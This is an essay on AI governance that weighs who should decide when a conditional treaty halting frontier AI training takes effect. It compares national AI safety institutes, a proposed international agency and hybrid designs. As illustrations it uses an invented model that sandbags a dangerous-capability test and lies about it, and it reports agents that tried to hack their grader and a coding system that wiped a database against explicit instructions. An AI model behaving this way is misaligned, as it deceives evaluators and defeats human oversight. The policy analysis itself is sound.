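# Who should decide when an AI halt treaty takes effect: AI safety institutes and the alternatives

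## The decision a conditional halt treaty leaves open

Under a conditional halt treaty, states agree to stop the training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, only once a stated danger is near. Until then, companies carry on much as before. The danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot reliably regain it. No state has signed such a treaty. Proposals for one specify what states must do once the danger is near, but are much vaguer about who gets to declare that it is.

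Otto Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a version of a conditional halt treaty in *Time* in 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came "too close to loss of control". Barten was building on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended in *Science* that year. These are promises that take effect if certain red-line capabilities appear in a frontier system. Barten says that how close is too close is an "outstanding question", and proposes that the AI safety institutes decide, largely because they know how to test models and are public bodies. He concedes that the question will remain difficult.

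The article gives one number, a risk limit for permitting a particular model. Companies could go on building more general systems if they showed a regulator, which Barten does not name, that the risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, which Barten gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. This limit does not determine when the general duty begins.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned the idea into a list of provisions. Models above a set amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training) would undergo audits, and if the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would ensure that its development paused. The 2024 halt covered all potentially unsafe training in every signatory state, while the 2025 pause would apply to a single model.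 The paper is inconsistent about who orders the pause. Its abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but in its recommendations the institutes make the finding and states carry out the pause. The difference would matter if a government disagreed with a finding.

### How it differs from an immediate ban

An immediate ban needs no later decision about when it takes effect. The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that pauses development worldwide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible and international negotiation to follow.

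Under a ban, governments judge the danger when they sign, and enforcing the ban afterwards is mostly a matter of measurement. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, one of those that Scholefield and colleagues review, would prohibit any training run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector can check a count of operations without judging whether people are losing control of AI. A conditional treaty postpones that judgement to an unknown date, when the model at issue may belong to one signatory's leading company and signatories will probably have more to lose by stopping than they do today. A ban also requires a later judgement, because someone has to decide when to end it. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would last until AI development can proceed without the risks that prompted the halt, and someone would have to determine when that condition had been met.

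### What counts as loss of control

The wording matters because definitions of "loss of control" set different thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for policymakers, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition because it confines emergency planning to catastrophic cases. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a much lower threshold, humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

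The two definitions can classify the same incident differently. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The paper says loss of control is arguably already happening under the European wording. It says such failures do not qualify under the Safety Report's wording, because people can easily recover from them. The paper relied on the report's 2025 edition, which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". A treaty that borrowed the European phrase could have obliged states to stop frontier training over an incident of that size.

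Stix and colleagues prefer to sort outcomes by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily and that falls short of a national-level event, for which they use a threshold of about $1.4 billion in losses. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. A halt treaty has to take effect before the strict kind, and presumably before the bounded kind too. Concrete descriptions of either kind are scarce. In 130 works, the team found only 12 scenarios specific enough to put a cost on.

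Control can also be lost in more than one way. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loss of control includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the passive case, competition and trust lead people to hand over decisions until these become too complex or opaque to oversee. This can happen without any single model crossing a threshold, so a trigger that depends on testing models one at a time would probably miss it.

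All of these definitions describe the event itself. The treaty requires a judgement beforehand of how near the event is, and none of the definitions provides a scale for measuring that. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies, covering systems available up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a term that describes the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a particular probability. The trigger authority, the person or body whose decision brings the duty to halt into force, would have to answer yes or no on the basis of evidence like this.

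### Institutes and evaluations

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, a centre in the Commerce Department, is now called CAISSI, its third name. Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the EU have similar bodies, and the institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, report that China had no official national institute as of early 2025, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did comparable work. This corrects the Time proposal, which lists China among the countries with an institute.

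The institutes' main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give a model research problems and count how many it solves, or put it in a situation where lying would help it and see whether it lies. How much the evaluator learns depends on access. With "black-box" access, the evaluator can only type questions and read answers. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it runs, and can train it further. The British and American institutes have tested models together before release, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A regulator can also put the burden of proof on the developer by asking for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a set limit.

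### One model, five acts

Suppose a company in California uses an unreleased AI model internally, and the model now does most of the research for its successor. A tester notices that the model scored far worse on a test of dangerous skills than its everyday work would suggest, and that it gave a false explanation for the low score.

The case is invented, but its elements are realistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, attributes a sharp acceleration since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them.

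Whether the Californian model brings frontier training to a stop depends on five acts, and one body need not perform them all.

Someone outside the company needs access to the model. It is not on sale, so nobody can test it by subscribing, and an institute that sees models only shortly before launch would see it months too late. The most telling evidence, the mismatch between the model's test scores and its performance in daily work, is in the company's internal records. Domestic law could open those records to a national institute, or a treaty could open them to foreign inspectors. Amodei proposes a third arrangement, in which independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Scholefield and colleagues point out that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction, in which case China would have to learn about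 the Californian model from the United States.

Once inside, the evaluators measure how much of the research the model does and try to establish whether the false explanation was a strategy or a by-product of their test setup. The two are hard to distinguish. Uuk and colleagues raise the same doubt about the published demonstrations of strategic deception, which may show genuine goal-directed deceit or only pattern matching under artificial prompts. The assessment ends in a report full of qualifications, which an institute, a private testing firm or the company's own staff could write.

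Then somebody has to make the halt finding, the conclusion that the facts in the report meet the treaty's test. Two experts can agree on every result and still disagree about the finding. One argues that control is intact because staff can still switch the model off. The other replies that a model which deceives its testers while designing its successor has removed the warning people would need before switching it off. Further experiments might reduce this disagreement, but some would remain because the experts also disagree about how much risk justifies stopping. A false alarm (a halt finding when loss of control was not near) would needlessly idle a large industry, while a missed alarm might lead to irreparable harm.

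Companies already claim a version of this decision for themselves. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei rejects a pause and says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, but he also describes a conditional halt that the developer itself would trigger: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

A halt finding becomes a binding duty only through a legal act called activation. The finding concerns one model in California, but under the Time proposal the duty would fall on every signatory, so laboratories in London and Shanghai would also have to stop their own potentially unsafe training. The treaty could make activation automatic or require governments to vote first. A vote would give the United States a chance to shield its company and other governments a chance to question the evidence, and the model would continue working on its successor while they deliberated.

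The last decision is when to lift the duty to halt. Suppose that eight months later the company reports that it has retrained the model and that the deception has gone. Its evidence is new test results, but the original problem was that the model misled testers. Much then depends on the default. If the halt continues until the trigger authority ends it, doubters can prolong it just by withholding their agreement. Those who want to resume need only wait if the halt lapses unless somebody renews it. Barten's article contains no procedure for lifting a halt, except perhaps the 0.002% test, which a company might use to regain permission for one model at a time.

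### Four candidates and where they part

Until recently, the question of who should decide when a halt takes effect mainly concerned think tanks. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed slower development within nine hours, but did not settle what "slow" or outside oversight would mean. Amodei insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. But once governments and companies are discussing how fast development should go, someone has to be able to say when it should stop.

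There are four main ways to decide when the treaty takes effect. The national AI safety institutes could decide together through the Network. States could set up a new international body with its own staff and mandate, as PauseAI and several draft treaties have suggested. Governments could keep the decision and take scientific advice. Or negotiators could write measurable thresholds into the treaty, so that the duty to halt begins automatically when a model crosses one of them.

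The candidates part on seven points, which the Californian case makes concrete:

1. Technical capacity: can anyone's tests show that this model is close to escaping control?
2. Access: who can reach a model that the company has not released?
3. Independence: could the trigger authority hold out against the government that funds it?
4. Standard of proof: how sure must it be, given what false and missed alarms cost?
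5. The record of weapons inspectors: what have states done when nuclear or chemical inspectors reported something unwelcome?
6. Voting rules: who votes, does any state hold a veto, and can the company or its government appeal?
7. Chinese acceptance: would Beijing stop its own laboratories because of a finding about an American model?

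## The case for letting AI safety institutes decide

Barten considers the AI safety institutes independent of the mostly private companies that build the models because the institutes are public. The Time article gives three other reasons for letting them decide: they are skilled at testing, governments have already set them up, and somebody has to answer the question.

Each of Barten's reasons can be developed further. On skill, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and with attracting top technical staff to government for less than companies pay. Several other national institutes use its open-source testing software, Inspect. Any other body given the power to trigger a halt would have to hire similar people or rely on their results.

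Otto Barten, a former engineer, says in the podcast interview *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025) that people who build a system think almost entirely about making it more capable, and that those at AI companies also have a financial stake in the result. He considers academics only somewhat better, because they want to publish before their rivals do. Barten concludes that people other than the builders should weigh safety against economic benefit, as governments traditionally have. His argument supports governments in general, but safety institutes also have staff who can run the tests and interpret the results. Some of those tests may also be unsuitable for private firms. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal that public auditors with security clearances should run the most intrusive ones, which may concern critical risks.

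The institutes already exist, which matters because there could be little warning. Barten thinks that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 invention behind today's language models, might bring human-level AI within a few months' training. Governments that waited for such a breakthrough before founding and staffing an organisation would probably be too late.

Who decides also affects which governments will sign. Barten sees no rational reason for a government that doubts the danger to refuse a conditional treaty, since it expects the condition never to be met. But this holds only if such a government trusts the trigger authority not to declare the condition met too easily. It may find a technical body with known methods easier to trust than a meeting of politicians.

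### From compute threshold to pause

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a procedure that begins with a threshold for training compute. The institutes would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to count compute. Experts disagree about whether to include computing done after the main training run. The paper does not recommend a specific threshold, and the international proposals it reviews would begin regulating at anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

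Crossing the threshold would only trigger an examination of the model, not a halt. But the threshold needs frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed number would let increasingly capable models escape examination. One draft treaty in the review would have states meet at least once a year to reconsider the figure, while two researchers cited in the paper think revision may be needed every couple of months. Institutes could plausibly revise it that often, but diplomats probably could not. Delegating the task has domestic precedents. The EU's AI Act leaves revision to its AI Office, and President Biden's executive order on AI left it to the Secretary of Commerce.

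Institutes or other public bodies would then test each model above the threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approve. The testers would have white-box access or "grey-box" access, which covers only part of a model's inner workings. Testing this early would reach a model like the invented Californian one in time. Accredited private firms could separately audit the company's security and management.

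The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, so an institute might have to examine and object to a system its own country's armed forces were building. Scholefield and colleagues also make no exception for an international research laboratory, though some other proposals would exempt one.

The institutes could require the developer to present a safety case showing that risk stays below a quantified level. The paper leaves that level open but cites, as an example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of keeping the probability of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Barten's figure of 0.002% a year, also borrowed from nuclear reactors, is five times stricter and is best read as an illustration.

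At the last step, the institutes judge whether the risk is unacceptable, but the wording leaves a gap. Under one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Under the next, states must pause development if the institutes determine that it does. Suppose the testers in California cannot tell whether the model deceived them on purpose. They are not convinced that the risk is acceptable, but they have not determined that it is unacceptable either. The company has failed the test in the first sentence, yet the second does not require the United States to stop it. Many real cases could be this ambiguous, so a treaty would have to specify which sentence applies.

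The judgement is also broader than a halt finding, because "unacceptable risk" in the paper includes malicious use and malfunctions other than loss of control. In the podcast interview, Barten adds that the duty to pause would apply only if nobody had conclusively solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. The institutes would presumably have to judge that too.

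Once the institutes had ruled, states would be responsible for enforcement. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that a new international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between governments, but its role would be limited to checking compliance.

### One institute or all of them

The proposal does not distinguish between two ways the institutes could decide. In the home-institute version, each national institute judges the models built in its own country, and the other signatories accept the result. In the Network version, the institutes decide collectively. The paper's abstract suggests the Network version, while its discussion of testing leans towards the home-institute version. Asked about reactions to the treaty in 2025, Barten called the choice between a network of institutes and one central organisation a matter of "relative details". The choice between one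 institute and the whole Network matters at least as much, because it determines whether other countries have any say over an American model.

The home-institute version depends on mutual recognition, in which each institute treats another's test results as its own. Scholefield and colleagues take the idea from Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), whose *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* summarises an expert workshop at Oxford. Mutual recognition is needed because institutes may not have the same access to a model. If only CAISSI can examine the Californian model's weights, UK AISI cannot repeat the test and must either accept the American result or do without one.

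One institute can reasonably accept another's result only if both measure risk in the same way. *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford brief on cooperation between the EU's AI Office and UK AISI, therefore recommends that the two align their methods for setting and measuring risk thresholds, so that each can recognise the other's measurements. It also advises them not to share information about sensitive risks that their monitoring finds. A common method would let officials in London understand an American result, but it would not let them check whether the Americans had applied the method properly.

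How much trust this requires depends on the result. If CAISSI clears the model, every other signatory has to accept the word of a competitor's own government and let that competitor keep training. If CAISSI finds an unacceptable risk, the other signatories don't have to do anything under the 2025 pause, but under the 2024 halt they have to stop their own laboratories because of evidence they have never seen. Home-institute decisions therefore fit the 2025 pause much better than the 2024 halt. Under both, the government with the most to lose from a finding of unacceptable risk hosts the only institute that can make one.

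The Network version is meant to avoid that, but it faces the same obstacle. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network*, sorts the two institutes' information by how risky it is to share. Evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of incidents can go to the Network by default. Access to unreleased models and pre-release test results should not, although the institutes might share them with particular trusted allies. Thurnherr reasons that companies could lose trust in an institute that spread their secrets, and that a leak could help competitors or hostile states.

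A halt finding about the Californian model would depend almost entirely on the kind of information that Thurnherr would withhold. The Network's members would then vote on a summary written by CAISSI, which is close to letting CAISSI decide. For a collective decision to mean much, the treaty would have to require the home state to give at least some foreign testers access to the evidence.

### What the Network does now

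The Network grew out of a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, which governments signed in Seoul in May 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the think tank CSIS, Italy and Germany had signed it and were potential members, but the United States announced that September that Kenya would take the final place. The Network began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them and is still not a member, so a Network decision would bind China, which the treaty needs, without giving it a seat.

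The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" in its mission statement, and its early work fit that description. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET* on the network's launch lists a first joint testing exercise, a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content.

The Network has since narrowed its purpose. Its members dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and says that public trust in AI is vital to its adoption. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their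 first best-practice guidance.

That guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), shows how far the Network's current work is from a halt finding. It is advice for third-party evaluators on running existing tests that a computer can grade, including how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's best performance and debug the test. It leaves out the tests most relevant to loss of control, which are tests of AI agents acting over long tasks, tests of how a model tends to behave, and attempts to break its safeguards. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which is most of what a trigger authority would do.

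UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the Network will next give particular attention to agents. It also describes advice from the French institute that evaluators short of resources should first ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. Anyone designing tests for a halt treaty would need to start with those questions. But even excellent guidance on agents would be only advisory, because the Network has no power to bind its members or anyone else.

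Its national members mostly lack such power too. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the research group IAPS, lists their functions as research, standards and cooperation, and Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* notes that they have no regulatory authority. The EU is a partial exception because its standards feed into a wider regulatory process. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, but *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) says that consequential choices remain, including what happens when its researchers uncover a serious risk. Barten is right that the institutes exist, but states would need a treaty and domestic law to create the job he wants to give them.

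### Objections and replies

Public ownership makes an institute independent of a company's shareholders but not of its own government. PBS News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI staff were informally answering to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026). A defender of the institutes can reply that several exist under different governments, so no single government can pressure them all. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

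An AI safety institute can be an honest broker only if it can see the evidence. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, when the administration withdrew the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). A government that wanted to prevent a finding that would trigger a halt could make the same request and keep it in place for longer.

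The institutes might also lose the cooperation they depend on if they gain power over companies. UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on goodwill. A company that welcomes free security testing may be less willing to work with a tester that can stop its training. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from an institute they no longer trust if no law forces them to share it.

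Thurnherr accepts that goodwill may matter less once the law lets the institutes compel disclosure, and a treaty that gave them the halt decision without that power would be badly drafted. But even with that power, as Thurnherr also mentions, an institute may not know what to ask for. A friendly company might volunteer that the Californian model's test scores don't match its everyday work, whereas a hostile one could answer every formal question correctly without mentioning it.

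The institutes may also disagree with one another. Scholefield and colleagues include no rule for that and write as though the institutes would reach a single determination of risk. Shared methods should reduce disagreement about measurements, which is the part of the problem the Network is working on, but they may not resolve disagreement about how much risk to accept. Thurnherr suggests that each jurisdiction might rightly want to set its own risk thresholds, as a political decision, while the likelihood of an event should be discussed on the basis of evidence.

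That distinction is the best defence the institutes' supporters have. Governments could fix the acceptable level of risk when they sign, perhaps near Barten's 0.002% a year, and leave the institutes to decide only whether a model exceeds it. That would be a technical question, provided the institutes' tests could estimate the risk precisely enough to compare it with the limit.

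## The case for a new international body

Even if CAISSI could measure the Californian model's risk precisely and found that it exceeded the treaty's limit, Beijing would have reason to suspect it of exaggerating, because a freeze would preserve the American lead. Better tests would not remove that suspicion, because it is about the people who run them.

In the full version of their draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues predict that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding AI chips. One remedy for this distrust is to let an organisation that belongs to no single government decide when a halt treaty takes effect. An essay on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog draws a parallel with nuclear technology, which exposed the limits of national regulation and led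 states to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The organisation would need its own treaty, because a government can redirect a national institute without consulting other countries. Its staff would have to answer to its own head, and its funding must come from many governments. Inspection rights may matter most. When the White House asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, Britain had no legal right to see them. Inspectors with a treaty right of entry would have had that right, and refusing them would clearly have breached the treaty.

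### The ISIA draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains the most detailed design for a new international body, the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The proposal calls for an immediate halt rather than a conditional one, and advises against smaller steps that would only keep open the option of a later shutdown. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and is unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late. A conditional treaty could still use the proposed agency, though the agency's designers would object to waiting.

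The ISIA would have three organs. Every member state would have one vote in the Conference of the Parties, which would set overall policy, adopt the budget and elect ten of the 15 members of the Executive Council. The other five seats would belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Executive Council would need a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall the agency's Director-General, and a simple majority for most other decisions. No state would have a veto, so the council could rule against the United States or China. A Technical Secretariat under the Director-General would track chips, inspect data centres and police restricted research.

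Article IV would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead under supervision. The developer's government would report each one in advance, supply the training code, let ISIA staff examine the data and provide copies of the model at intermediate stages on request. If monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the ISIA could order a pause in that run, or in a class of runs, until it judged that training could safely continue.

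A trigger authority would need a power much like this. An order covering a class of runs could stop similar work in California, London and Shanghai at once. But the draft doesn't define "worrisome", and it leaves unclear whether the Director-General could issue the order alone or would need a council vote.

The pause power would apply only to fairly small models, as a backup to the ban, which would already have stopped anything larger. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its later draft, GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, over ten times the ISIA draft's ceiling. Under a conditional treaty, frontier training would be legal until the trigger, and the same order would have to stop projects on which companies had spent billions. States might trust an agency to pause small models but not to halt frontier training.

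An emergency provision in the ISIA draft may be more useful. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General could change the training thresholds immediately for thirty days. The change would then lapse unless the council approved it, by majority vote if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. A Director-General could therefore stop all supervised training for a month by cutting the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations. If a conditional treaty included a similar power, one official could activate the duty to halt on the day the Californian testers reported. Governments would then deliberate during a halt, and a state that wanted to protect its company could not delay the halt by prolonging the debate.

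Scher and colleagues would not wait for an official to make that decision. Because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, they prefer limits that are too strict to limits that come too late. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once a model can do a large part of AI research, it can find more efficient algorithms that compensate for restrictions on hardware. Governments then have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which takes more invasive measures.

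The hypothetical Californian model has already reached that stage, so a body that could only pause training could not stop its research. The trigger authority would have to act earlier than in the Californian case or have some power over existing models.

### A council of two

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published its redraft of the agreement (Scher et al.), which replaces the ISIA with a Coalition Technical Body and gives most control to the two leading AI powers.

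| | ISIA draft | November 2025 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Council decisions | Mostly by simple majority | By consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions |
| Funding | All member states, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members only |
| Start of a supervised run | Allowed after 30 days unless the agency objects or extends its review | Only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing |
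| Information about declared runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |

Scher and colleagues say this division of power reflects geopolitical realities. No agreement can work without the United States and China, and states can adapt an agreement faster if fewer must consent. These are good reasons, but they weaken the case for a neutral agency. In MIRI's earlier design, an international staff would reassure both rivals. In its later design, the rivals also send their own inspectors and can overrule the staff.

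The redraft keeps the pause order, but its vetoes make a training run easier to block before it starts than to pause once it is under way. China could block a supervised American run by withholding its inspectors' approval, but after the run had started, the United States could veto an order to pause it. Evidence that control is slipping might well appear only during training.

### Other designs and the appeals of 2026

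Some proposals would give an international body a smaller job. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others for an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether a country's oversight of civilian AI met international standards. Other states could then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or refuse to export chips to those countries.

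A certifier of this kind would examine regulators, so it would need much less access to company secrets than the ISIA. But it would be poorly suited to making the finding that triggers a halt. American oversight could meet every standard while the Californian model deceived its testers. And if the certifier withdrew its approval, one country would face trade restrictions, whereas a conditional treaty needs a halt in all of them.

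In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) would also leave most regulation to national governments. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor their rules, and an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would control advanced chips.

PauseAI goes further and wants an agency like the IAEA to approve large training runs before they begin. Such an agency could refuse permission when it is unsure about a model, whereas under a conditional treaty, training continues until the agency is sure enough to make a halt finding.

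Support for international action grew in September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development. Four days after that call, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, published on the website Just Security, that such warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) in *Time*. The article points out that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and says they must now do the same for AI.

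The World Health Organization (WHO) is a closer precedent for a trigger authority than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The head of the WHO can declare an international health emergency after consulting an expert committee, without a vote by governments, but the measures that follow are only recommendations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the IAEA's core powers as including inspecting facilities and verifying that states keep their non-proliferation commitments. A trigger authority would combine the WHO head's power to declare an emergency without a vote with a binding effect that neither organisation's findings have by themselves. Governments would be granting a new power, even if they copied the rest of the organisation from an existing one.

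*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If this is right, an international inspectorate would have a lot to verify and audit, though a finding that the halt should take effect would require more than an audit.

### Time, staff and secrets

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. States approved its statute in October 1956, and the IAEA came into existence in July 1957, about three and a half years after the speech. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect more than four years later, in April 1997, when the OPCW began work. That doesn't count the time spent negotiating the convention. The AI safety institutes' Network began work six months after its founding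 statement, but its members did not have to negotiate any powers for it.

The ISIA draft has a much tighter schedule. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states would have to find their large clusters of AI chips and move them into declared facilities, while ISIA staff inspected sites and accompanied transfers. States would have to create the agency for AI, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the draft notes, could rely on one that was already more than a decade old.

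A conditional treaty gives states more time than a ban to set up its agency, which has to be ready when the danger is near rather than on the day the treaty takes effect. Nobody knows how much time that is. States could also begin hiring before the treaty takes effect, as they did for the OPCW, whose preparatory commission started work in 1993. It would also help if the United States and China took the early steps MIRI suggests, notifying each other of major training runs and jointly testing ways to verify limits before agreeing to anything binding.

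MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) makes a more hopeful comparison to former enemies who formed defensive coalitions against an urgent common threat. Fear could speed up negotiations, but governments that sign a conditional treaty have not yet agreed that the danger is near, and they would feel the greatest urgency when they already needed a working agency. In a talk on the proposed treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher presents the historical precedents as evidence that states have done similar things to some extent, but warns against treating the plan as normal.

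The agency could also struggle to hire people who can tell strategic deception from a quirk of the test, because AI companies can pay them far more. UK AISI's success in recruiting suggests that salary is not an absolute barrier, but the supply of such people is limited. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. For the more demanding job of developing a frontier model, a note in the ISIA draft cites David Luan, who led Amazon's research on artificial general intelligence. He said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to do this with a huge computing budget.

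Scher and colleagues see the small number of researchers as an advantage because it makes a research ban easier to verify, but it also makes recruiting harder. The agency MIRI proposes would at least be hiring after a ban had put many of these researchers out of work, and MIRI would fund places for them in safer research. The agency for a conditional treaty would have to recruit while AI companies were still expanding.

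An international body could also put the secrecy of model weights at risk, because its staff would include nationals of rival states and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Under the ISIA draft, agency staff would examine data under supervision, with safeguards against copying and a log of what they had seen. The redraft adds that inspectors may not take data or storage devices away from the training site. Yet both drafts oblige states to provide copies of the model on request and leave the details of this monitoring to an unwritten annex. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their proposal.

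These rules would apply to models far behind the frontier. The Californian company would probably insist that inspectors test its model on its own premises and computers. The inspectors could still run white-box tests there, but they would also need proof that they were testing the model the company used every day, since a company that wanted to hide something could show them an earlier version.

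### Institutes test, the new body decides

A new agency would depend on national bodies for years, and perhaps permanently. Under the ISIA draft, each state would create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions, and information gathered by member states would be a key source for the ISIA. For a conditional treaty, the institutes would be the obvious source of test results.

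The treaty could turn this dependence into a division of labour, with the institutes running the tests and the new body making the finding that triggers a halt. Scholefield and colleagues would leave that judgement to the institutes. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, comes closer to this division. It assigns political decisions to a council, scientific advice to a commission and monitoring to an agency.

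In the Californian case, CAISSI would test the model with a few of the new body's staff present and give the body the full results. If the results were ambiguous, the body could ask a second institute to repeat the test at the company's site. The Director-General would then decide whether to make a halt finding. If the treaty copied the ISIA draft's emergency provision, the duty to halt would begin at once and lapse after thirty days unless the council confirmed it.

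The hybrid has practical advantages. The body could begin with a small expert staff, which would make it easier to recruit for and faster to set up. The model weights could stay where they were. The body would also settle disagreements between institutes. China could take part through its institutions that already do comparable work, without first joining the Network.

Its main weakness is that the home government could still control the evidence. If the White House told CAISSI to delay its tests or keep the foreign observers out, the Director-General would have nothing to base a finding on. The body would therefore need its own inspectors, even if it seldom used them. Under the ISIA draft, a majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host state would have to grant access within 24 hours. States could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the inspected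 state would have to approve the team's members, which would give it another way to cause delay.

The treaty could also penalise obstruction. The ISIA draft makes failure to give the agency enough access to data a ground for refusing permission to train. A conditional treaty could similarly count missing evidence in favour of a halt. The United States would then have a reason to open the Californian laboratory. However, if the halt applied everywhere, British and Chinese laboratories would have to stop because the United States had refused access. A rule that stopped only the obstructing state's laboratories would be fairer, and other governments would probably find it easier to sign.

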